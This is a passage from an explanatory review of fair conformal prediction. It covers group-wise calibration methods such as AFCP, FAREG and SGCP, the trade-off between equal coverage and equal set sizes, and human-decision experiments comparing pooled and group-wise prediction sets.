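The method reports an attribute as selected only if every assumed label leads to the same choice. This usually happens with a large sample, because one case has little influence on the miss rates. The union in the last step is therefore rarely very large.

Zhou and Sesia show that the guarantee holds even though the same data are used to choose a group and to calibrate on it. They imagine an oracle that knows the new case's true label and uses it to select the group. The oracle's choice does not depend on the order of the cases, so the new case is still exchangeable with the calibration cases in its group, and the oracle's prediction set has at least 90% coverage. The real procedure tries every label, including the true one, and takes the union of the resulting sets,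 so its set always contains the oracle's.

The method guarantees at least 90% coverage for people who share the new case's value of the selected attribute. If it selects no attribute, it guarantees only marginal coverage. An extension can select two or more attributes.

In the Nursery experiment, Zhou and Sesia added random noise to the labels of the rare occupation category, so that the classifier would find it hard to predict as well as having little data on it. They report these averages over 100 repetitions, with half of the cases used for calibration:

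| Cases | Calibration | Coverage, hard group | Labels per set, hard group | Coverage, everyone | Labels per set, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Pooled | 39.9% | 1.561 | 90.0% | 1.375 |
| 1,000 | Union over single attributes | 92.8% | 3.585 | 95.2% | 1.655 |
| 1,000 | Every intersection | 100.0% | 4.000 | 100.0% | 3.997 |
| 1,000 | AFCP | 90.6% | 3.505 | 92.8% | 1.486 |
| 5,000 | Pooled | 64.1% | 2.037 | 90.1% | 1.085 |
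| 5,000 | Union over single attributes | 90.4% | 3.341 | 92.8% | 1.180 |
| 5,000 | Every intersection | 100.0% | 4.000 | 93.9% | 1.342 |
| 5,000 | AFCP | 89.1% | 3.263 | 91.6% | 1.156 |

With 1,000 cases, pooled calibration produces sets that miss the true label for 60% of the hard group, even though overall coverage is exactly on target. AFCP corrects this and adds only 0.11 labels to the average set, less than the other two remedies add.

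But the correction does not affect most of the people in that average. In the other two occupation categories, the average set grew by no more than 0.013 labels. In the hard group, it grew from 1.561 labels to 3.505 out of four, so the typical set rules out one label or none. Noise in this group's labels limits how well any method could do, so the experiment shows that AFCP finds and corrects low coverage, but not that the corrected sets would be much use to the people in the group.

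AFCP can also fail to detect a poorly covered group when data are scarce. In simulated medical data with six diagnoses, Zhou and Sesia made one group, a tenth of the population, harder to diagnose. With 200 cases, the significance test often selected no attribute, so coverage in this group was only 83% under AFCP, compared with 73% under pooled calibration. A variant that always selects an attribute reached 95%, with an average of 4.9 diagnoses per set. The variant is the better choice if the developer already knows that some group is poorly covered.

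### Groups that no single attribute reveals

AFCP's basic version checks one attribute at a time, so it would miss the problem in the example with older women and younger men. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* gives a similar example, in which a classifier does badly on white women and Black men. Half of each sex and half of each race are then hard cases, so neither attribute reveals the problem by itself.

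Xu and colleagues therefore train a neural network to find the group. Their method, FAREG, compresses each person's features into a short numerical code and uses it to estimate the probability that the person belongs to an under-covered group. The network is trained to find the group with the lowest coverage. The group must contain at least 30% of the calibration cases in their simulations and 10% in the Nursery experiment, because without a minimum the network could pick out just the few cases whose sets had missed the true label. FAREG then uses the probabilities to draw several groups at random (20 in the simulations), computes a threshold from each, and returns the union of the resulting sets and the pooled set.

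The theorem states that coverage is at least 90% in each selected group, but its proof is less secure than AFCP's. Xu and colleagues apply Zhou and Sesia's argument to their learned groups, and that argument requires the selection method to treat the new case like all the others. FAREG trains its network on the calibration cases alone and then reuses them to set the thresholds. The proof does not explain why the new case and the calibration cases are still exchangeable after this training.

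In the experiments, coverage was close to the target. On simulated data with 2,000 cases and a hard group similar to the one in the example, FAREG covered 90.4% of the hard group with 2.76 labels per set, while the method of Gibbs and colleagues covered 81.9% with 2.53. The hard group was about half of the population and FAREG's overall coverage was 94.4%, so coverage in the other half must have been about 98%. Like AFCP, FAREG raises the lowest coverage without lowering the highest.

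Xu and colleagues also used American census data to predict which of four income brackets a person belonged to, after corrupting the labels of young men and older women. FAREG covered 89.8% of these two groups combined, and a two-attribute version of AFCP covered 83.9%. The average set contained 3.31 of the four brackets under FAREG and 3.17 under AFCP, so both methods excluded less than one bracket on average.

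Xu and colleagues acknowledge that learned groups can be harder to interpret than groups defined by recorded features. They can partly recover which features matter by perturbing the code and seeing how the reconstructed features change. Still, a hospital that promises 90% coverage to women can say who is entitled to it, and this is harder when a network defines the group.

### Calibration without explicit groups

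Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, object that protecting the hardest group can enlarge everyone's prediction sets and make more work for the doctors who read them. Their method, SGCP, needs no protected attributes and does not assign anyone to a single group.

SGCP learns a small number of typical score distributions and describes each person as a weighted mixture of them. The mixture estimates how high the true label's score tends to be for similar people. SGCP then converts each label's score into a percentile of that person's mixture and applies one pooled threshold to the percentiles. For example, a score of 0.85 might be at the 95th percentile for a patient whose cases are usually easy and at the 70th for one whose cases are usually hard. With a threshold at the 90th percentile, the prediction set excludes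 the label for the first patient but includes it for the second.

If the learned distributions were exactly right, the true label's percentile would be equally likely to take any value in every group, and coverage would be equal everywhere. A finite sample cannot ensure this, so SGCP guarantees only marginal coverage. For a group G, Zhong and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1−α−Δ_G, where Δ_G is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of percentiles in the group and in the whole population. With a 90% target and a gap of 0.06, coverage in the group is at least 84%. A developer does not know Δ_G in advance and needs data on group membership to estimate it, so checking whether SGCP's predictions are fair requires protected attributes, even though making the predictions does not.

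Zhong and colleagues measured how far each group's coverage was from 90%, above or below, and averaged the distances. On simulated heart and lung diagnoses with six labels, SGCP reduced the average distance from 14.5 points under pooled calibration to 4.2, while the average set shrank from 2.309 labels to 2.225. AFCP reduced the distance to 4.6 points with an average of 2.432 labels per set, and FAREG to 4.7 points with 2.579. On hospital records from MIMIC-IV, a large clinical database, the distance was 0.5 points for FAREG and 0.8 for SGCP, but FAREG's sets were slightly larger. Zhong and colleagues left AFCP out of this test because it was too slow.

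These results suggest that better information about individual uncertainty can improve group coverage without larger sets, at least on some data. Other figures in the same comparison are difficult to explain. Pooled calibration guarantees 90% coverage but covered only 84% of cases on Nursery over 20 runs, a shortfall that is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Calibrating every intersection should keep each group's coverage between 90% and 100%, so the average distance from 90% should be at most 10 points, apart from noise in small test groups. Zhong and colleagues report 15.5 points on Nursery and 19.7 on the hospital records. On Nursery, SGCP was still 11.8 points from the target on average.

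## Why equal coverage makes set sizes unequal

Group-wise calibration changes only the thresholds, not the classifier or the score, so the only way to raise a group's coverage is to raise its threshold. A higher threshold admits wrong labels along with true ones. Cresswell and colleagues built their case against equalised coverage on this fact. Pooled calibration usually undercovers the group for which the model is less accurate (the hard group). Equalising coverage raises that group's threshold and lowers the easy group's. The hard group's sets then grow and the easy group's shrink, so set sizes that were similar beforehand become unequal.

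### A worked example

Suppose a classifier with four labels serves two equally large groups. The true label's score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.5 in the easy group, and between 0 and 1 in the hard group. In both groups, wrong labels' scores are uniformly distributed between 0.4 and 1, so the share at or below a threshold t in that range is (t−0.4)/0.6. The calibration set is large enough that sampling error doesn't matter.

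Coverage at threshold t is t in the hard group, while in the easy group it is 2t up to t = 0.5 and 100% above that. Each case has one true label and three wrong ones, so the average set size is the coverage plus three times the share of wrong labels admitted.

A pooled threshold must give 90% coverage on average. Any threshold above 0.5 covers everyone in the easy group, so the pooled threshold has to cover only 80% of the hard group, which it does at 0.8. Two-thirds of wrong labels score at or below 0.8, which adds two labels to the average set. The easy group's sets therefore contain an average of 1 + 2 = 3.0 labels, and the hard group's contain 0.8 + 2 = 2.8.

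With separate thresholds, 90% coverage requires a threshold of 0.45 in the easy group and 0.9 in the hard group. At a threshold of 0.45, one in twelve wrong labels is included, so the average set contains 0.9 correct labels and 0.25 wrong ones, or 1.15 in total. At 0.9, five in six wrong labels are included, so the average set contains 0.9 correct labels and 2.5 wrong ones, or 3.4 in total.

A developer who wants equal sizes instead could leave the hard group's threshold at 0.8 and lower the easy group's to 0.76. Both groups then have sets averaging 2.8 labels, but coverage is back to 100% and 80%.

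| Policy | Threshold, easy | Threshold, hard | Coverage, easy | Coverage, hard | Set size, easy | Set size, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% | 80% | 3.00 | 2.80 |
| Equal coverage | 0.45 | 0.90 | 90% | 90% | 1.15 | 3.40 |
| Equal size | 0.76 | 0.80 | 100% | 80% | 2.80 | 2.80 |

Equalising coverage widens the gap in average set size from 0.2 labels to 2.25. Most of the change comes from the easy group, whose sets lose 1.85 labels while the hard group's gain 0.6. The pooled threshold was wasteful for the easy group because every label it admitted with a score between 0.5 and 0.8 was wrong. Across both groups, the average set shrinks from 2.9 labels to 2.275, so the separate thresholds are more efficient overall. The hard group's larger sets miss the true label 10% of the time instead of 20%, but they don't rule out much because they average 3.4 labels out of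 four.

A developer could also keep the hard group at 90% coverage and use a threshold of 0.88 to enlarge the easy group's sets to an average of 3.4 labels. Set sizes would then be equal, but coverage would be 100% for the easy group and 90% for the hard group, and the easy group's extra labels would help nobody. Romano and colleagues made the same objection to lengthening one group's intervals artificially. In this example, coverage and set size can both be exactly equal only at useless settings. At 40% coverage or less, no set contains a wrong label, but most sets are empty. At 100%, every set can contain all four labels.

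### What holds beyond the example

In *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction* (2026), Gao, Liu and colleagues, including Cresswell, worked out how general this pattern is. Their theorems describe whole populations, so they don't involve calibration noise.

They start with a conservation law for pooled calibration. Let p_g be group g's share of the population and ε_g the difference between its coverage and the target. If scores vary continuously, so that ties don't matter, then

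Σ p_g ε_g = 0

Overall coverage is an average weighted by group size, so coverage above the target in one group offsets coverage below it in another. In the example, half the population is 10 points above the target and half is 10 points below. A small group can be further from the target than a large one. If the hard group made up only a fifth of the population, the pooled threshold would be 0.5, and coverage would be 100% in the easy group and 50% in the hard one. In simulations with groups of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, Gao and colleagues found that the smallest group was furthest from the target in all 40 runs once the groups' scores differed enough.

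The law only requires the deviations to balance, and they would balance if they were all zero. A further theorem gives them a minimum size:

SD(ε) ≥ m × SD(q)

SD is the standard deviation across groups, weighted by their shares, and q is the threshold each group would need for 90% coverage. The factor m measures how densely each group's scores are packed between its own threshold and the pooled one. When the scores are denser, using the pooled threshold changes coverage more. The theorem assumes that the scores have no gaps in that range. The worked example breaks this assumption because nobody in the easy group has a true-label score between 0.5 and 0.8. The assumption holds if the easy group's scores run from 0 to 0.9 instead. The groups then need thresholds of 0.81 and 0.90, the pooled threshold is about 0.853, and each group's coverage is 4.74 percentage points from the target, compared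 with the theorem's minimum of 4.73.

### Does equal coverage exclude equal size?

According to the theorem at the centre of the dispute, exact equal coverage produces unequal average set sizes. The theorem assumes that scores vary continuously and that raising the threshold never makes the average set smaller. It also assumes that there is a reference group for which at least one other group needs a threshold as high or higher, and that every such group has larger sets than the reference group when both use the reference group's threshold.

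By assumption, the harder group has larger prediction sets than the reference group when both use the reference group's threshold. Raising the harder group to its own threshold can enlarge its sets but not shrink them. The gap in set size is therefore at least as large as it was at the shared threshold.

That condition already assumes much of the conclusion, and it can fail. In the worked example, the reference group has to be the easy one, with a threshold of 0.45. At that threshold, the easy group's sets average 1.15 labels and the hard group's only 0.70, because the hard group's sets miss the true label more often and include just as many wrong ones. The condition fails here, but equal coverage still produces a gap of 2.25 labels, so the condition is sufficient for a gap but not necessary.

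But the condition can't simply be dropped. Suppose every score in the hard group, for true and wrong labels alike, is double the corresponding score in the easy group. The classifier then separates true labels from wrong ones equally well in both groups. The pooled threshold is again 0.8, which gives the easy group 100% coverage with an average of 3.0 labels per set, and the hard group 80% coverage with an average of 0.8 labels. Separate thresholds of 0.45 for the easy group and 0.9 for the hard group give both groups 90% coverage and an average of 1.15 labels, so equalising coverage removes a size gap of 2.2 labels.

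The conflict between equal coverage and equal set sizes therefore depends on why one group's scores are higher. If the model is only less confident about that group, separate thresholds can equalise coverage without making set sizes unequal. They can't do this if the model is worse at telling the group's true labels from wrong ones. Real classifiers probably have some of both problems.

Gao and colleagues also prove the reverse result, that equal sizes produce unequal coverage. They assume that scores are spread without gaps along the range over which each threshold moves, and that set size changes smoothly there. Let λ be the common size. If λ lies between the sizes that two groups would have under equal coverage, the group whose sets have to shrink ends up below the target by at least

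(m/V) × (its size under equal coverage − λ)

Here m is the lowest density of the group's scores over that range, and V is the fastest rate at which its sets grow with the threshold. Coverage for the group whose sets have to grow ends up above the target by a similar amount. In the worked example, the hard group has m = 1 and V = 6, so shrinking its sets from 3.4 labels to 2.8 must lower its coverage by at least 0.6/6, or 10 percentage points, which is also the actual drop.

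Gao and colleagues compare their results to the impossibility theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues. The results are similar, but those theorems need only unequal base rates and imperfect prediction, which are almost universal. Gao and colleagues' proof that equal coverage prevents equal set sizes depends on a comparison of set sizes that a developer would have to check.

### How large the effect is in real data

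Gao and colleagues measured the trade-off on three datasets with a 90% coverage target. Bias in Bios contains online biographies of men and women, which a classifier sorts into ten professions. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the classifier decides whether one implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. Its ten groups are genres of text, such as government documents and telephone conversations, so it tests the mathematics but not the effects on protected groups. FACET contains photographs of people in 20 occupations, grouped by how old they look.

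The first three columns of figures are root-mean-square averages across groups, which give more weight to large deviations. The last two are derived from the results Gao and colleagues give for each group.

| Dataset | Coverage error, pooled | Change in set size after equalising coverage | Change in coverage after equalising size | Largest size gap, pooled | Largest size gap, equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
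| Bias in Bios | 0.0015 | 0.0051 | 0.0017 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| MultiNLI | 0.0150 | 0.0532 | 0.0209 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| FACET | 0.0083 | 0.1717 | 0.0199 | 0.41 | 0.83 |

The last two columns matter because set sizes can change without becoming more unequal. In the example with doubled scores, sizes change a great deal and the gap disappears. In all three datasets, however, the gap widened.

Some of these effects are tiny. On Bias in Bios, pooled coverage was off by 0.15 percentage points, and equalising coverage changed set sizes by an average of about one label per 200 biographies. The classifier was right about 89% of the time, so 90% coverage required hardly more than its best guess, and the average set contained 1.02 labels. On FACET, where the classifier was right 70% of the time, the average set contained 2.17 labels, and equalising coverage changed set sizes by an average of about one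 label per six photographs.

Chance alone could explain two of the three pooled coverage errors. Even if every group's true coverage were exactly 90%, test sets of these sizes would typically show errors of about 0.0015 on Bias in Bios, 0.0096 on MultiNLI and 0.0093 on FACET. The measured error is clearly larger than this only on MultiNLI. Gao and colleagues examined how many calibration cases it takes for the error to stand out from noise, but they kept the test set fixed and treated its result as the truth, so their check could not detect chance variation in the test set. In their Bias in Bios results at 95% coverage, for example, men and women needed almost identical thresholds, so a pooled threshold should have caused practically no error, but the measured error was 0.0021, which is more than at 90%.

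The results for older people in FACET are another sign of noise. The test set included only about 190 of them, and their coverage under the pooled threshold was about one point too low. Yet their own threshold, computed from the calibration data, was lower than the pooled one, so switching to group-wise calibration shrank their sets by 0.34 labels and could not have raised their coverage. In four of the ten MultiNLI genres, set sizes also changed in the opposite direction from the one that would have corrected coverage in the test data.

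The simulations are cleaner because the true score distributions are known. With eight artificial groups, the change in set size after equalising coverage grew as the groups' scores moved apart, and reached 2.86 labels where the theoretical minimum was 2.13. But the simulations had no labels, and Gao and colleagues assumed a straight-line relation between threshold and set size. The results therefore confirm the algebra but don't show how large the effect is for real classifiers.

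Cresswell and colleagues found much larger gaps in the sets they prepared for their experiments. On FACET, the largest difference in average set size between groups was 0.75 labels under pooled calibration and 3.16 under group-wise calibration. The difference rose from 0.03 to 0.43 on biographies, and from 0.07 to 0.71 on RAVDESS, which contains recordings of male and female actors expressing eight emotions.

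Both teams used FACET with the same image classifier, so the difference between gaps of 3.16 and 0.83 labels must come from other choices. Cresswell and colleagues had 4,000 calibration photographs, 299 of them of older people, while Gao and colleagues had 11,776. With 299 cases, the standard deviation of a group's coverage is about 1.7 percentage points. Liu and colleagues warn that fitting separate thresholds to small samples can create artificial differences between groups, so some of the 3.16-label gap may be artificial.

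The two teams also prepared the images and set up the score differently, and the score can turn a small difference in thresholds into a large difference in set size. On FACET, both used a score that adds up label probabilities and adds a small penalty for each additional label. Gao and colleagues set the penalty at 0.02. Once the most likely labels account for nearly all the probability, each further label adds little more than 0.02 to the score, so raising the threshold by 0.01 adds roughly half a label to the set on average. People of unknown age needed a threshold only 0.008 above the pooled one, but their sets grew by 0.33 labels.

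In the biographies, the gap also seems to depend on the quality of the classifier. Cresswell and colleagues' classifier was right 79% of the time and produced a gap of 0.43 labels, while the one with 89% accuracy produced a gap of 0.009. The two studies used different lists of professions and different scores, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but one would expect a better classifier to produce a smaller gap.

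### When the conflict shrinks

Equal coverage and equal set sizes do not conflict if all groups need the same threshold for 90% coverage and have equally large sets at that threshold. Pooled calibration then achieves both without separate calibration for each group. Equal thresholds alone are not enough, because one group's wrong labels may still score lower and enter its sets more often. Whether groups need the same threshold can also depend on the coverage target. On Bias in Bios, the thresholds for men and women were nearly the same at 95% coverage but differed slightly at 90%.

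If a classifier's best guess is right more than 90% of the time in every group, sets at 90% coverage need contain only about one label for anyone, so set sizes need not differ much between groups.

Better data on the hard group can bring it closer to this point. In the worked example, suppose more training data lowers the hard group's true-label scores so that they run from 0 to 0.6 instead of 0 to 1, while wrong-label scores stay the same. The group then needs a threshold of 0.54 instead of 0.9, and its sets shrink from 3.4 labels to 1.6 on average. The easy group's sets still average 1.15 labels, so the gap falls from 2.25 labels to 0.45 while coverage stays at 90% in both groups, which changing the thresholds alone could not have achieved.

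Even a perfect model may produce larger sets for one group than for another. Suppose a model gives the correct probability of each of four diagnoses. For patients in one group the probabilities are 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and for patients in the other they are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. A set with 90% coverage needs one diagnosis for the first group and three for the second. Sets of two diagnoses for everybody would give 95% coverage in the first group and 70% in the second. More training data can't help, because the model's probabilities are already correct for these features.

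Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tilted Mondrian*, a later paper by the same team, express this limit as a minimum average set size:

average size ≥ exp(H − h(α) − α ln(K−1))

K is the number of labels, and H is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the label remains once the features are known. The term h(α) is −α ln α − (1−α) ln(1−α). The formula counts an empty set as one label and applies to target coverage above 50%. With four labels and 90% coverage, the bound gives a minimum of 1.29 labels if the features always leave two labels equally likely, and 2.59 if they leave all four equally likely. The bound is loose, since the sets would actually have to average 1.8 and 3.6 labels. A better model or more training data can bring a group's sets closer to the minimum, but only more informative features, such as an additional medical test, can lower the minimum itself.

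Better training can also make the sets more efficient. Bach (2025), in *A Convex Loss Function for Set Prediction*, points out that minimising average set size at a given overall coverage penalises a miss equally in every case. Holding coverage constant from case to case requires a penalty that varies, because an extra point of coverage takes more labels in a hard case than in an easy one. Bach proposes a way to train a model on all these penalties at once, and on synthetic data it did better than methods that aim only at overall coverage. The experiments did not involve protected groups, and the method improves the trade-off as far as possible but does not remove it.

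A developer should find out where the size gap comes from before looking for better data, because overall averages can be misleading. Suppose a clinic's prediction sets average 1.2 labels for women and 1.4 for men in routine cases, and 3.0 for women and 3.2 for men in complex ones. Women have smaller sets in both kinds of case. But if 70% of women and 20% of men have complex cases, women's sets average 2.46 labels overall and men's average 1.76. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, and the remedy would be better information about complex cases, whatever the patient's sex.

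*Tilted Mondrian* documents such reversals in real data. In 20 combinations of profession and coverage level on Bias in Bios, the gap between men and women within the profession had the opposite sign from the overall gap. Reweighting the data so that the model's predictions for men and women had similar profiles left only two reversals.

Developers can also change the score, which the basic argument holds fixed. The method in *Tilted Mondrian* divides each group into strata, such as levels of education, and compares the groups' average set sizes within each stratum. It raises the scores of the group with the larger sets, which removes labels from those sets, and lowers the scores of the other group. It then calibrates each group separately, as usual. The adjustments come from separate data, so every group keeps its guarantee of at least 90% coverage.

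The improvements were modest. The largest gap in set size within any stratum fell from 0.180 labels to 0.142 for predicting occupation from American census data, and from 0.188 to 0.146 for predicting income. It fell by only 0.002 labels on Bias in Bios and a survey of how Americans spend their time. Coverage changed by no more than 0.04 percentage points in any of the four tests. The method narrows gaps between men and women with the same education, for instance, but does not aim to close the overall gap between the groups.

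## Experiments with human decision-makers

Unequal set sizes matter for fairness only if people make worse decisions when sets are larger. Several experiments have measured how prediction sets affect human accuracy. Cresswell and colleagues also measured whether the sets improved accuracy more for some protected groups than for others, and their results are the main empirical evidence against equalised coverage.

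### Do smaller sets help people more?

In an early study, *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) found that prediction sets helped people, but that conformal sets could be too large to be useful. Their experiment had only 15 participants per condition. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, point out that this was probably too few to detect a difference in accuracy.

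In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) report a larger trial, which shares three authors with the later one on fairness. They preregistered it by publishing their plan in advance. Participants named an object in a photograph that they saw for 0.22 seconds, chose the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classified a name in a Wikipedia sentence, for example as a politician or a sports team. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw conformal sets. The conformal sets had about the same coverage as the sets of three but were smaller, averaging 1.68, 2.49 and 1.82 labels on the three tasks respectively.

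People with conformal sets were the most accurate in all three tasks. On the Reddit comments, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people who saw three labels. Another 50 people saw larger conformal sets, averaging 2.77 labels instead of 2.49, and were right 56.9% of the time. This drop of 2.2 percentage points has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so it could be due to chance. Sets helped most when they were singletons, and the larger sets included fewer singletons.

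In the later paper, Cresswell and colleagues cite this trial to support the claim that set size influences human accuracy more than coverage does. The trial only weakly supports that comparison because, by design, it held coverage constant between the two kinds of set. It could show that size matters, but not that coverage matters less.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) provide better evidence on set size in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*. They worked out every prediction set that their classifier and calibration data could produce for each of 1,200 photographs of animals, vehicles and everyday objects. They then collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people. Because the same photograph appeared with sets of different sizes, they could separate the effect of set size from the difficulty of the image. People were more accurate with smaller sets,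 except on very easy images.

The prediction being tested applies to sets that contain the true label. When a developer raises a threshold, some sets gain only wrong labels, which makes the choice harder, but others gain the true label, which makes a right answer easier or, in some systems, possible. In the main version of the experiment, participants had to choose from the set, and they did better than when they could also answer "Other". The same restriction has since worked in a different setting. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), 1,600 people played a wildfire-fighting game, and those whose options an AI had narrowed did about 30% better than those playing alone.

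Coverage matters a great deal when people must choose from the set, because they cannot be right if it omits the true label. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, define harm as occurring when someone who would have been right alone is wrong with the system. They assume that anyone who can find the true label in a larger set can also find it in a smaller one that still contains it. Under this assumption, harm occurs exactly when the person would have been right alone and the set omits the true label.

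One argument for equalised coverage, which the fairness experiments did not test, applies when people must choose from the prediction set. Forced choice does harm when the set omits a correct answer that the person would have chosen alone. Suppose people working alone are right in 70% of cases in each of two groups, and the sets are equally likely to omit the correct answer whether or not the person would have been right. If pooled calibration gives 100% coverage in one group and 80% in the other, forced choice harms nobody in the first group and 14% of the second. With 90% coverage in both, it harms 7% of each.

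Results with long lists of labels are more mixed. Zhang and colleagues recruited 600 people to label photographs with one of 1,000 categories. Average accuracy was 41% for people with no help, 63% for those who saw the model's top label, 64% for those who saw its top ten and 66% for those who saw a conformal set. Conformal sets therefore had only a small advantage over the other two kinds of help.

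On ordinary photographs that the classifier found hard, people with conformal sets were right 74.2% of the time when the sets averaged about 8 labels and 52.8% when they averaged about 51. But these were different photographs, and those with larger sets may also have been harder for people. The pattern did not hold for hard photographs that Zhang and colleagues had distorted with blur, snow or frost, where accuracy was 45.1% with sets of about 30 labels and 51.1% with sets of about 91. On easy distorted photographs, people with conformal sets were right 79.5% of the time, compared with 89.6% for people who saw only the top label.

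These trials therefore support a link between smaller sets and better decisions, at least for fairly short lists of labels, but they didn't compare protected groups. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues came closest with an exploratory analysis, not in their preregistered plan, of results by type of object in their photographs. Where the model was especially inaccurate, as with bandages and batteries, people given sets tended to do worse than people without help. This suggested that a model's weaknesses could carry over to its users.

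### A trial with protected groups

Cresswell and colleagues published their fairness trial at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They recruited 600 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They preregistered the hypotheses that prediction sets can help people more with some groups than with others, and that group-wise calibration makes this disparity larger than pooled calibration does.

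Each of the three tasks had 200 participants. They chose one of 20 occupations for a FACET photograph, one of ten occupations for a Bias in Bios biography, or one of eight emotions for a RAVDESS recording. The photograph disappeared after one second. The FACET groups were younger people (under 25), middle-aged people (25 to 65), older people (over 65) and people of unknown age. The other two tasks compared women and men.

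Within each task, Cresswell and colleagues randomly assigned 50 people to each of four arms: no help, average-k sets, pooled conformal sets and group-wise conformal sets. Everyone answered 20 practice cases and then 50 that counted, which gave 30,000 counted answers across all tasks. Participants with sets saw the stated coverage and could choose any label, including one outside the set. Everyone saw the correct answer after each case. Each person received one of ten fixed samples of cases, so people in different arms often judged the same ones.

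Average-k sets aim for a chosen average size, k. The developer takes the model's probabilities for every label in every calibration case and finds the cut-off that an average of k labels per case exceed. With 1,000 cases, ten labels and k = 1.5, the cut-off keeps the 1,500 highest of the 10,000 probabilities. Cresswell and colleagues adjusted k until coverage was about 90%. The method lacks the conformal guarantee, but in practice it resembles pooled calibration with the simplest score, since both keep every label whose probability exceeds one cut-off. The average-k arm can therefore serve as a second pooled arm with a different score.

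### Two measures of unequal benefit

The simpler measure is disparate impact in percentage points. For arm t and group a, the benefit is

δ(t,a) = accuracy with sets − accuracy without help

and disparate impact is the largest difference in benefit between any two groups:

Δ(t) = max over a, b of [δ(t,a) − δ(t,b)]

If sets raise accuracy from 60% to 70% for one group and from 60% to 65% for another, disparate impact is 5 percentage points.

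This calculation treats every answer as independent, although some participants are better at the task than others. For the formal analysis, Cresswell and colleagues used a regression that allows for similarity between one person's answers:

logit P(correct) ~ arm × group + difficulty

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and the multiplication sign means that the effect of each arm may differ between groups. The size of a case's pooled conformal set serves as the measure of its difficulty. From the fitted probabilities p, they computed an odds ratio for each arm and group, and then the largest ratio between two groups' odds ratios:

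OR(t,a) = [p(t,a) / (1 − p(t,a))] / [p(control,a) / (1 − p(control,a))]

maxROR(t) = max over a, b of [OR(t,a) / OR(t,b)]

In the example, the odds rise from 1.5 to 2.33 in the first group and from 1.5 to 1.86 in the second. The odds ratios are 1.56 and 1.24, so maxROR, which would be 1 if both groups benefited equally, is 1.26.

The two measures can give different results. If accuracy rises from 50% to 60% in one group and from 80% to 90% in another, disparate impact is zero, because both gain 10 points. But the odds ratios are 1.5 and 2.25, so maxROR is 1.5. Neither scale is obviously the right one for fairness, so a conclusion that holds on both is more convincing. In this trial, group-wise calibration did worse than pooled calibration on both scales.

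### What the trial found

Cresswell and colleagues report these odds ratios, in which a value above 1 means that the sets helped:

| Task | Group | Average-k | Pooled | Group-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACET | Younger | 1.19 | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| FACET | Middle | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| FACET | Older | 1.17 | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| FACET | Unknown | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Bias in Bios | Women | 1.91 | 1.46 | 1.91 |
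| Bias in Bios | Men | 1.42 | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| RAVDESS | Women | 1.32 | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| RAVDESS | Men | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.12 |

Prediction sets usually helped the human decision-makers. In Bias in Bios and RAVDESS, every odds ratio except the 1.12 for men was significant at the 5% level. The evidence was much weaker on FACET, where only two of the twelve odds ratios were significant at that level.

The next table shows the largest gaps between groups in coverage (in percentage points) and average set size (in labels), together with maxROR:

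| Task | Sets | Coverage gap | Size gap | maxROR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACET | Average-k | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| FACET | Pooled | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| FACET | Group-wise | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Bias in Bios | Average-k | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| Bias in Bios | Pooled | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Bias in Bios | Group-wise | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| RAVDESS | Average-k | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |
| RAVDESS | Pooled | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
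| RAVDESS | Group-wise | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |

Group-wise calibration brought coverage closer to equality in every task, as expected, but it also gave a higher maxROR than pooled calibration each time. Cresswell and colleagues take this as strong support for their second hypothesis. On FACET, the model was most accurate for younger people, and prediction sets helped participants most with that group. For older people and those of unknown age, participants given group-wise sets did slightly worse than participants without help. Cresswell and colleagues call this pattern, in which "the rich get richer", a Matthew effect.

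### How much could be chance?

The paper has no direct test of the difference between the pooled and group-wise arms, and no margin of error for maxROR. The design allows a rough estimate of both, assuming that answers are independent, that three-quarters are correct, and that the groups appeared as often as in the test data. These assumptions are probably not far off, because they yield almost exactly the same set of significant individual odds ratios that Cresswell and colleagues found.

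Because maxROR compares the two groups that differ most, it tends to exceed 1 even when all groups benefit equally. On these assumptions, chance alone would typically produce a maxROR of about 1.1 in a task with two groups and about 1.4 on FACET, which has four groups of very different sizes. The pooled result on FACET, 1.26, is below 1.4, and the group-wise result, 1.51, is only a little above it. FACET by itself is therefore hardly any evidence that the benefit was unequal in either arm.

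The odds ratio of 0.91 for older people is especially uncertain. They appear in only 91 of the 1,400 test photographs, so each participant saw about three such photographs. Each arm therefore has about 160 answers, based on roughly 30 different photographs. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.55 to 1.5, so the effect could be substantial harm or substantial help.

The tasks with two groups are more informative. In Bias in Bios, pooled sets helped somewhat more with biographies of men, while group-wise sets helped more with those of women. This shift is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. In RAVDESS, pooled sets helped about equally with recordings of women and men, while group-wise sets helped more with those of women, a shift of about two standard errors.

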